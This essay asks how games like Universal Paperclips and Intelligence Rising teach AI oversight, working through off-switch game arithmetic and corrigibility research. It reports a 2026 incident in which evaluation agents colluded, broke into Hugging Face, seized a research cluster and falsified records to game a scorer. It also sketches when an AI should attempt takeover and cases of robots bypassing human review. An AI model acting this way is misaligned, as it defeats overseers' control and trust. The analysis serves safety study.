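*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models the choice as a game between a robot and a human. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows whether the action would be good.

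Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4 on average. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.8 × 10, or 8. The robot gains 4 by waiting. It leaves the off switch alone because it can learn about its own goal from the human's decision.

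Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, the gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases (here 8) and the expected harm from the bad ones (here 4). If the human always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The same reasoning explains why free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off on average.

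The human's choice must depend on what the action is worth. If lightning disabled the robot half the time, whatever it was planning, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot should act at once.

The AI in *Universal Paperclips* can't learn anything about how to make more clips from its supervisors' veto, so it has no reason to wait for their approval in order to learn. Trust is only a limit for it to raise. To make players value oversight, a designer would have to score them on what the humans want and hide from them which actions the humans would regret.

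### Mistaken people and overconfident machines

Real reviewers let some bad actions through and stop some good ones. The example gives these averages:

| Reviewer | Average value of an action |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Perfect | 8 |
| Misses 30% of bad actions | 6.8 |
| Stops 30% of good actions | 5.6 |
| Makes both mistakes | 4.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 2 |

Stopping good actions does more damage here because they are four times as common as bad ones. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) shows that whether the robot waits depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and whatever the pattern of human error.

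A robot may be right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because its task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

The same reasoning is dangerous in an overconfident robot. Suppose the robot is trying to help the human and believes that 99% of its actions are good, so it expects an average of 9.7 from acting at once. The reviewer catches every bad action but also stops 5% of the good ones. The robot calculates that waiting would reduce the average to 9.4, so it bypasses the reviewer. If only 80% of its actions are actually good, the human gets an average of 4 instead of the 7.6 they would have got with review.

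*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version of the model, proves that when the human is fallible, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it has some uncertainty about what the human wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the result fails when the robot starts from a mistaken idea of human values. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the wider theory behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person wants by observing and interacting with them. In one of Carey's examples, a programming error has a one in ten chance of making the robot count harm as benefit. In half of those cases, the robot ignores the order to shut down and causes a loss of 50.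 The average loss is therefore 2.5, more than the 2 points that the best possible outcome is worth.

If engineers build the robot to obey every shutdown order regardless of its beliefs, the human can earn 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the robot finds a route on which the human never gets to press the button. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when their other safeguards have failed, so it should work even if the robot's beliefs are unsound.

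*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes work by Milli and colleagues showing that when people make mistakes, a machine that correctly infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. The disagreement over oversight is therefore largely about how far to rely on the machine's judgment of what people want. In a game, the designer settles this by deciding how often that judgment is right.

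The reviewer may also know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an AI that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
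|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best by approving the code only on the new system, which earns 1 on average. The pair does better, earning 1.75, if the AI runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. This is true even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make it best for the AI to defer less. A player who reviews a machine's actions therefore needs to see what the machine knows about those actions, which an "approve" button alone doesn't show.

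The original result also assumes a single decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. If the robot proposes the bad action and the human orders it to shut down, the robot learns that this action is bad. But it could still earn points from the other action in the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on. Giving the human a "wait" option solves this, because a human who chooses "shut down" over "wait" must think that nothing else is worth trying.

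They also drop the assumption that asking has no downside. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but almost useless. The best robot asks only when the answer is likely to be worth the interruption, and sometimes acts on an uncertain judgement without asking.

### When the machines outrun the reviewer

In an idle game, requiring approval for every action soon loses the player most of their potential points. Suppose the player's machines can take 100 actions a tick (one step of the game's clock), while a person can review only 5. If each action earns 8 points with a perfect reviewer and 4 without one, requiring approval yields 5 × 8, or 40 points a tick, while the unreviewed machines earn 100 × 4, or 400. Review doubles the value of each action but cuts the total by 90%. The reviewer would have to check 50 actions a tick to match the unreviewed score.

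A player who watches only the score will remove the reviewer. The player could instead have the reviewer check 5 actions and let the other 95 go ahead, which earns 420 points. The reviewer then adds only 20 points, or 5%, and if the machines grow to 1,000 actions a tick, the same 20 points add only half a percent. If the reviewer's wage were 25 points a tick, the player would do better without a reviewer in either case.

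Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem if the game made it easy. Each reviewer adds 20 points a tick until every action is checked, so a player should hire 20 at any wage below 20 points a tick. The dilemma appears only when the player can add machines much faster than reviewers.

AI companies face a similar shortage. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Reviewing a billion decisions by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 17,000 people working full time for a month.

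Another automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a person. Anthropic's staff also supervise agents and check code, but The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

A game could offer the same remedy by selling an automated reviewer. If the reviewer checked all 100 actions and missed 30% of the bad ones, the score would rise to 680 a tick. The player would have no reason to go back to a human reviewer unless the 6 bad actions it missed each tick could do lasting damage.

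### When one mistake can end the run

Suppose each bad action also has a 1% chance of permanently ending the run. The unreviewed machines take about 20 bad actions a tick, or 200 in ten ticks. The chance of surviving all 200 is 0.99^200, or about 13%. A player is certain to survive if a perfect reviewer must approve every action.

This is not yet enough to make caution the winning strategy. The table assumes that a disaster wipes out the whole score.

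| Length of run | Score with full review | Unreviewed score if the run survives | Chance of surviving | Unreviewed score on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ticks | 200 | 2,000 | 37% | 732 |
| 10 ticks | 400 | 4,000 | 13% | 536 |
| 12 ticks | 480 | 4,800 | 9% | 430 |
| 20 ticks | 800 | 8,000 | 2% | 144 |

After ten ticks, a player without a reviewer has probably lost everything, but playing without review still gives a higher average score than full review. Full review has the higher average only from the twelfth tick. If players kept their points after a disaster, playing without review would stay ahead for much longer. A designer therefore has to make the run long enough for the danger to matter, or reward survival itself.

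Players would face a more interesting decision if they could choose how many actions to allow without review, in addition to the 5 that the person checks. In a ten-tick run, allowing about 40 unreviewed actions a tick gives the best average score, nearly 900, but in a run of 50 ticks or more, it is best to allow none. Players could learn from their own losses that the right amount of oversight depends on how much future play they could lose.

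Over ten ticks, the automated reviewer lets through 60 bad actions, which leaves a 55% chance of survival. Its average score is still far higher than that of full human review, which scores higher only in runs of about 47 ticks or more.

Rarer disasters are harder to teach. If each bad action had only a 0.01% chance of ending the run, about 82% of players without a reviewer would survive 100 ticks. Most of them would finish with a huge score and have good reason, from experience, to think review is a waste of time. The other 18% might blame chance. A single run gives players little evidence about rare events, so a designer could show the results of many runs together.

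### What a game would need, and which games have it

The arithmetic suggests three design rules:

- Oversight must yield information that can change what the player does.
- The capacity to review must lag behind automation.
- Some losses must be irreversible.

Few existing games include informative oversight. The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* never inspect an action, and safety centres in the *Civilization* mod slow a counter without revealing anything about the AI. *Survival of the Best Fit* comes closer, because at first the player reads each applicant's CV before deciding whom to hire. In *The Monitor*, a browser simulation, the player reviews an AI agent's actions directly.

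What a reviewer learns from a bad action can also be worth more than stopping it. In the example, a person who checks 5 actions a tick finds one bad action on average, and stopping it saves 20 points. Suppose the player can trace that action to a fault that causes one in twenty of the machines' mistakes. Repairing the fault turns one bad action a tick into a good one, which adds 30 points to every later tick. A game that let players trace and repair faults would give them a reason to keep a reviewer who sees only a small part of the work.

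Review could become less informative as the machine learns. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and its AI learns to ask when the risk is high and act alone when it is safe. A player might reasonably allow more unreviewed actions as the machine improves. To keep oversight useful, the designer could occasionally introduce a new kind of action that the machine misjudges with complete confidence.

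*The Monitor* clearly meets the capacity rule, since players have 60 seconds to review 40 actions, or 1.5 seconds each. *Survival of the Best Fit* also meets it once investors demand faster hiring. In *AI Lab*, mmilovanovic87 wanted players to feel the temptation to cut corners, but the game's "alignment decay" is a maintenance problem and doesn't by itself limit how much a person can check.

The *Civilization* mod and *The Choice Before Us* have the clearest irreversible losses, since reckless development in both games can make everyone lose. In *A browser game about AI safety*, Nick explains that the good side often wins in fiction simply because it is good, and that he wanted his game to feel as unforgiving as reality. The loss in *AI Lab* is milder, because revenue collapses and mmilovanovic87 lists prestige among the game's features. In *Universal Paperclips*, humans permanently lose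 control of the Earth, but the player benefits.

The irreversible loss also has to be one that better oversight could have prevented. An unavoidable loss, like the fixed ending of *Survival of the Best Fit*, can't show whether oversight was worth its cost. A designer could put a review desk like the one in *The Monitor* inside a laboratory like Nick's, and let players decide how many actions to allow without review. After a disaster, the game should show which action caused it and whether anyone had reviewed that action. Otherwise players could easily mistake the result of their own decision for bad luck.

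## Where do the simplifications mislead players?

Even a game with a review desk and irreversible losses would leave out most of the world. Nick writes of *The Choice Before Us*, "It's not a simulation and I made tradeoffs for fun," though he also tried to stay faithful to the spirit of reality. He hopes players will share the game with friends who have heard of alignment but don't see why it matters. Those friends can't easily tell which rules Nick thinks are realistic and which he added for fun.

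Simplifications matter when players could mistake them for facts about AI. Most do no harm, because players recognise them as simplifications. For example, players of *Universal Paperclips* are unlikely to think that a cure for baldness really takes 20,000 operations.

### The quarrel over SimCity

Critics had a similar argument in the 1990s about *SimCity* (1989), in which the player zones land, sets taxes and watches a city grow. In *Seductions of Sim* (1994), the sociologist Paul Starr recalls complaining to his eleven-year-old daughter that the game was biased against mixing homes and shops. "It's just the way the game works," she said. He had recently heard much the same at the White House, where he was working on President Clinton's health plan. When he criticised an assumption in the model that Congress's budget office would probably use to assess the plan, a colleague told him not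 to bother. Starr called the model inside *SimCity* an "unreachable black box", and worried that players would absorb its assumptions without noticing.

At least one player seems to have done so. The history site Bunk quotes a fan who told the Los Angeles Times in 1992, "I became a total Republican playing this game." The remark may have been a joke, and it isn't evidence of how the game affected other players.

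Bogost answered a similar criticism from the sociologist Sherry Turkle. As quoted in Grand Text Auto's *EP 8.2* (2008), he argues that players can see how a simulation runs because playing it means finding that out, and that players who accept its assumptions haven't learned to play critically. The post applies this to Starr's daughter, who understood how the game worked, whereas most people who hear a budget office's conclusions never see the model behind them. A commenter objected that the urban model that influenced *SimCity* came with a 300-page book that critics could dispute, while the game's assumptions are never stated. The post's author agreed that having a feel for a system is different from being able to describe it.

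Bogost's answer works best for rules whose effects vary during play. Players of *Universal Paperclips* soon learn how prices rise. But the supervisors never refuse a request, so nothing in the game would lead players to question that rule. They need a real case to compare it with, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best documented one so far.

### What happened in July 2026

The main accounts of the Hugging Face incident are *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that many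 agents shared. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages there. About 1,200 eventually took part, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Agents on the board soon found a shortcut to the correct answers, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An AI system classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that worry about the scorer kept many agents going.

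The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team noticed both |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the shared software store until it failed | OpenAI opened a security investigation, then rebuilt the store, which erased the messages |
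| 8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had already restarted its tests |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 13 July | Turned back to OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach |
| 19–21 July | Gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI detected the activity, began stopping the tests and announced its part in the breach |

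*Universal Paperclips* anticipated some of this. The agents accumulated access, as players accumulate memory, and went far beyond their task for the sake of a score, apparently without malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The game was less accurate about what kind of AI would do this and how people would react.

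### One mind with one goal

For most of *Universal Paperclips*, the AI is a single mind with a single goal. Someone who knew AI only from the game might look for a single scheming AI behind the July attack, but the investigators found many agents. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but it didn't lead the attack and seemed to lose interest in it. OpenAI writes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". In one message, an agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause.

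Many of the agents' goals also changed, from solving their own tasks to fooling the scorer and finally to working for what they called the collective. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that other agents could learn from the results. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical".

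A fixed goal also encourages players to read the paperclip story as one about an AI that takes an order too literally. In Wired, Yudkowsky instead describes an AI whose makers "lose control of what goal it is carrying out" as it improves.

Goals do change in the third stage of *Universal Paperclips*. The more the player trusts the probes, the more of them drift away and fight the player. In July, agents changed course partly because other agents influenced them. OpenAI believes the agents first learned to communicate without permission by generalising from training in which it let agents work together.

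In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suggests another cause of drift. Unless a central authority enforces paperclip production, machines that put slightly more effort into copying themselves will eventually outnumber those that put more into making clips. Suppose one machine in a thousand is of a type that grows 11% a generation, while the rest grow 10%. The faster type will make up half the population after about 760 generations. Arun also suggests that agents running identical software might cooperate almost perfectly, but the July agents ran nearly identical software and still got in one another's way.

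Even so, a single mind is a useful simplification. A player can follow one agent's reasoning from start to finish, which nobody could do with 1,200. It is also partly accurate, since more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in. But a player who controls the only AI never learns that one agent might report the others. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which one did. In a game with many agents, the player's job could be to get one of them to alert people.

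### A takeover that can't fail

The humans in *Universal Paperclips* can't defeat the player. Adam Rogers nearly failed at the game while writing about it for Wired, but only because he had spent his resources badly and couldn't get enough memory to release the HypnoDrones. Lantz told him this was a flaw in the game's design and explained how to add memory by changing a value in the code.

Yudkowsky, who spent some hours playing an early version, thinks the game shows a real understanding of AI, despite some narrative licence. He told Rogers that its AI is smart and strategic, and builds the HypnoDrones but doesn't release them until it is ready. "You just win," he said, with no need for a long war with the humans.

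His verdict concerns an AI far more intelligent than people. He has spent years warning about such systems, so he is well placed to judge whether the game matches the theory, but a match wouldn't show that the theory is true. The July agents can't show whether it is true either, because they were much weaker than the AI he has in mind.

A system can be both very skilled and badly mistaken. The agents got past the defences of two companies, yet they could have earned full marks by handing in answers they already had. Players of *Universal Paperclips* rarely meet this combination because they can see from the counter exactly what counts. The agents were also less strategic than Lantz's AI. They often reasoned about getting round automated checks, but investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

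Guaranteeing the AI's victory also removes an important decision, which is whether and when to attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI will make a million clips if it behaves, a billion if it takes over, and none if it tries and fails. It should try as soon as its chance of success is better than one in a thousand. But if its chance is 10% today and will be 50% in a year, it should wait, unless people have more than an 80% chance of catching it before then. Players who had to make this choice would learn that monitoring helps because, if people are likely enough to catch the AI, its best option is to act early, when it will probably fail.

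### People who never respond

The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* never notice anything wrong. Players may conclude that people would be helpless against a capable AI, or too foolish to look. In July people did look, but often too late or in the wrong place.

The OpenAI leaders who handled the security investigation of 5 July didn't know about the message board, although an internal team had seen agents using one in May. They dealt with the failed software store, and the tests resumed. OpenAI detected the later activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

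People may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but don't know what it was. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The game exaggerates how inattentive supervisors are, but the weakness is real. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. It also makes sense that nobody in the game resists once the HypnoDrones are out, since the drones then control everyone who could.

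The game is more misleading about what happens after a mistake, because its supervisors never get a chance to learn from one. After July, OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed training. It also told staff to pause any activity that sets off a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These changes didn't prevent the incident that led to September's pause, but the company caught it and stopped. Some of the laboratory games show people responding before a disaster, through the treaties in the *Civilization* mod or Nick's safety framework.

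### Oversight as one number

Players of *Universal Paperclips* learn to think of oversight as an amount. Once they raise Trust to 100, their supervisors ask no more questions. By that measure, OpenAI might have looked well protected in July. It was monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its main training runs and of most agents that wrote code for its staff, but it wasn't monitoring the tests in which the attack began. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

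An average can easily hide gaps in monitoring. If a company monitors 95 of its 100 AI projects and the other five test hacking ability, a progress bar would show 95% even though the company sees none of its most dangerous work.

A single number also can't show whether the overseers' information is reliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The cases they found were small, obvious tests meant to help fool the scorer. To get through so much material, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

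Designers have a good reason to use one number anyway. Will Wright, who created *SimCity*, told Starr that he deliberately exaggerates effects in his models to give players feedback, since the results of many real decisions would be too small to notice. Trust gives players that feedback. A designer could keep the number but let it be wrong, for instance by counting only the machines the supervisors can see. Players would then have a reason to ask what the number leaves out.

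### Safety at a known price

In several laboratory games, as in the race example, the player trades speed for safety at a rate the designer sets. Players may come away believing that safety always slows a laboratory down and that its managers know by how much.

Starr found a similar fault in *SimHealth*, a game about American health policy. It made players choose between liberty and equality, and between community and efficiency, as if more of one always meant less of the other. He pointed out that cutting administrative waste can serve both efficiency and the community, and that a central task of policy is to make progress on several values at once.

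Safety and speed can also go together. Suppose a serious incident stops work for six weeks, and monitoring adds one week to a project but cuts the chance of such an incident to a sixth of what it was.

| Chance of an incident without monitoring | Average delay without monitoring | Average delay with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
| 30% | 1.8 weeks | 1.3 weeks |

On average, monitoring adds half a week to the project in the first case and saves half a week in the second. A manager who doesn't know the chance of an incident can't tell whether monitoring will slow the project down or speed it up.

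OpenAI was in much the same position before July. It found afterwards that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI already had these safeguards, but it had run the tests with fewer of them to find out what its models could do. It would have learned less about that with all of them in place. Monitoring would probably have interfered less with the tests.

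Still, the designers are right that safety can be expensive. OpenAI reports that its repairs after July took a great deal of engineering work and delayed its research. A fixed price also gives players a choice they can understand at once. To make the price less misleading, a designer could hide it at first and let players pay for tests that reveal it.

### Disaster as a restart or a reward

Once Rogers had his extra memory in *Universal Paperclips*, he destroyed the world, "Which is the point, of course." The game rewards the player for this with new machines and a much faster counter. A player could treat the end of humanity as a joke and think no more about it.

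The reward is also the best argument for the design, because the takeover is a success by the AI's standards and a defeat screen would hide that. Players who enjoy the success and then remember the people feel the difference between the AI's goal and their own. But the game never shows the people again, so players have to remember them unprompted.

Restarts also mislead players by suggesting that the next attempt begins with the old problem gone. When OpenAI rebuilt its software store in July, it erased the agents' messages and started the tests again. Within a day, new agents were exchanging messages. The rebuild had removed the message board, but the model kept the habits it had picked up in training, much as a player keeps a permanent bonus after a prestige reset. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had been increasing during that training.

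People do learn from disasters they survive, and OpenAI calls the July attack a "warning shot". One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees but adds that it "might be the last one we get". A game could reflect this uncertainty by allowing restarts after smaller disasters but not telling players how many remain.

### Teaching or advocacy?

The reviewer for Rhizome objects to the paperclip story itself and finds the idea of one all-powerful AI remote compared with the political and economic forces behind AI development. In the reviewer's view, the story is really about accumulation, and Bostrom criticises the race to build AI without examining the economic system that produced it. The reviewer also doubts that a machine that clever would misunderstand its makers' intentions, or would destroy people when it could use them.

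The events of July provide some evidence on both sides. Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and decided to continue. Evidently a system can understand what people want and still not do it, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky have long argued. But the events also seem to strengthen the reviewer's complaint about what the story leaves out. OpenAI ran risky tests with reduced safeguards, and its early warnings didn't reach the people who needed them. A player who is always the AI learns little about how a company comes to do this, which the laboratory games are better suited to showing.

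Defenders reply that the paperclip machine was never a forecast. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal arouses little emotion. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) reports that Bostrom wanted to expose mistakes in how people imagine superintelligence, such as picturing it as a very clever maths nerd. This defence suits an essay better than a game, because players may spend hours with the machine without ever seeing the argument that Bostrom presents alongside it.

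Whether such games are advocacy depends partly on what their makers want. Grand Text Auto describes an openly political example, *September 12th* (2003), in which the player fires missiles at terrorists in a village. The missiles often also kill civilians, whose mourners become terrorists. The game's makers call it a simulation, but its message is so blunt that players can easily recognise it and disagree. Nick doesn't call his game a simulation, but he hopes to persuade. "Sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't," he writes. Someone who rejects his view of AI might find that worrying, because an essay gives reasons that a reader can answer.

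*Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, a commentary on the wider dispute about persuasive games, accepts that some of them leave players nothing to do but receive a lesson, though it doesn't treat this as a problem unique to games. A designer with strong opinions can still teach well if players can discover where those opinions might be wrong.

Players can question a game's simplifications if they can change its rules. Play the Past's *Seeing Like SimCity* recommends opening the black box, debating its assumptions and teaching children to hack the simulation. In a game about running an AI laboratory, players could delay the rival and see whether caution still loses. But they need to be able to change the assumptions that matter. *SimHealth* let players adjust some of its assumptions, but Starr found that they couldn't access its basic structure.

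Players also need a reason to look for the simplifications. Rogers opened the code of *Universal Paperclips*, but only to give himself enough memory to release the drones. If he had been discussing the game with someone, they might have asked why the supervisors let him release them.

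## What do a facilitator and a discussion add?

In a facilitated game, somebody has the job of asking such questions. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies developing AI. A facilitator runs the session, decides the consequences of the players' actions and leads a discussion at the end.

### From free-form play to rules

Shahar Avin, who managed the *Civilization* mod, began the project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, he was inspired by a 2017 visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he joined a three-person role-play about AI that "did not end well".

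*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early games, in which players often chose their own roles and could try anything they could think of. They taxed technology companies, stole research and lobbied governments. A game lasted four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated and acted both privately and publicly, and then the facilitator told them how the world had changed. In one game, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a population mostly content with a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. AGI existed, but sources in the game ranged from 25% to 75% confident that it was safe.

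The results of free-form games depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about AI, and the games varied too much for anyone to find patterns. Avin and colleagues therefore wrote a more structured version for eight players. Two play the president and the defence chief of the United States, and two play their counterparts in China. The other four play the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet and Tencent.

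In this version, players unlock AI technologies in a fixed order, as in *Civilization*. Each organisation divides a limited supply of "talent" between research and products, and rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one die shows a six. A company that puts six units into research has a 67% chance of success. If it moves two of them to a product it can sell now, the chance that the research succeeds falls to 52%. Because a good decision can still fail and a bad one can succeed, the group can discuss afterwards how much of the result was due to luck.

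No dice table could cover every treaty or law that players might propose, so the facilitator still has to judge many policy choices. The rules help by adding a number called "world chaos", which rises as AI makes the world less stable.

CSER's current sessions usually have 4 to 12 players and last about four hours. Each round covers two years, and most games run for five to seven rounds. Later changes gave the players victory conditions and simplified the technology. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022.

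### What the facilitators saw

By the time of their paper, Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. They found that cooperation on safety helped everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. Players reached agreements more easily if they started early or recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe technology that was nearly finished. A shared threat sometimes led them to forgive earlier spying and sabotage.

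In almost all the games, players also kept developing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when they couldn't say what the next advance was worth or when earlier ones had proved dangerous. This is hard to interpret because it resembles how people play *Cookie Clicker*. The players may have been acting as real laboratories would, or they may have wanted to unlock the technologies they saw on a chart.

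*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It reports that races destabilised the simulated world, that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and that the interests of companies and nations were hard to align.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) gives the games too much credit when it says the project "validates growing alarm" that competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The facilitators were reporting on a game they had helped design and whose outcomes they had partly decided. They already thought races were dangerous, and could have noticed reckless teams more readily than careful ones. The players weren't a random sample either. According to the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration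 of AI Futures*, they were invited for their background in developing or regulating AI.

A short game also leaves out some of the reasons real companies have for caution. A team that plays for four hours has no worried researchers like those OpenAI had when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it will never meet the people its product might harm. It also has little time to benefit from waiting.

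Avin and colleagues cite better evidence for role-play in general. In forecasting studies, people who acted out a conflict predicted the real participants' decisions much more accurately than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. The researchers could check those predictions against how the conflicts had ended, which isn't yet possible for a game set in 2035.

### Playing against people

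A person can respond to offers that the game's designers didn't foresee. A human rival can agree to share safety research, break the agreement, or demand an inspection first. Avin and colleagues saw alliances form between governments, companies, and even the heads of competing laboratories. Some players went outside the research rules and founded new organisations.

People can also play the AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a role-play based on *AI 2027*, its scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen players. Others played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one player represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler rolled dice to determine what the AI valued,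 and the result was an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

In the AI Futures exercise, the dice allow for an AI that turns out to share human values. This partly addresses Mike Cook's complaint about the *Civilization* mod, in which AI always turned against people unless they prevented it. Somebody still has to choose the odds, and in Adler's session AI advanced at the pace of the *AI 2027* forecast. Players could explore what to do if that forecast was right, but they couldn't learn from the exercise whether it was. Adler also points out that a real superintelligence would plan better than he could.

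The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a public session advertised by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, has separate roles for an AI company's leaders and its safety team. In *AI Lab* or *Project Basilisk*, one player controls the whole company, so the safety staff can never disagree with the boss or hide bad news.

Facilitated games are also easy to adapt, since a new scenario needs no programming. *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes how organisers ran the AI 2027 exercise once as written to learn how it worked. They then wrote a version about animal welfare, with parts for meat companies and animal advocates, and played four rounds in three hours.

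Exercises of this kind can reveal gaps in oversight that a single Trust score would hide. RAND, an American research organisation, ran some in Europe. Its report, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, says participants spent time debating what they were facing because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis. Governments that had only the developer's account of its model couldn't confidently judge the risk. The supervisors in *Universal Paperclips* have the same problem, but the player never hears them discuss it.

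The main disadvantage is how much time these games take. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had the usual 4 to 12 players, they reached at most 516 people in four years, while *Universal Paperclips* reached 450,000 in 11 days. A four-hour session takes 20 minutes to an hour of the facilitator's time per player, and with at most 12 players in each, a school with 120 pupils would need at least ten sessions. Players may also struggle. Avin and colleagues found that many had little idea what the head of an AI laboratory does, and that some felt so overwhelmed by the choice of research that they picked at random.

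### What happens in a debriefing

A debriefing is a guided discussion of what people have just done and what they can learn from it. In Intelligence Rising, it immediately follows play. The facilitator reveals whatever was secret, and the players judge how well they met their characters' goals. They also say what surprised them and record any disagreement with how the facilitator decided the results of their actions.

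Those disagreements are useful because the facilitator's opinions are built into the game, much as a programmer's are built into *SimCity*. Starr's daughter could only accept how the game worked, but a player in a debriefing can ask the facilitator why a treaty failed and dispute the answer. Avin and colleagues tell players in every debriefing that the game assumes fairly rapid progress in AI, which experts disagree about. A facilitator who is less open about such assumptions could use the discussion to make a personal opinion sound like a result of the game.

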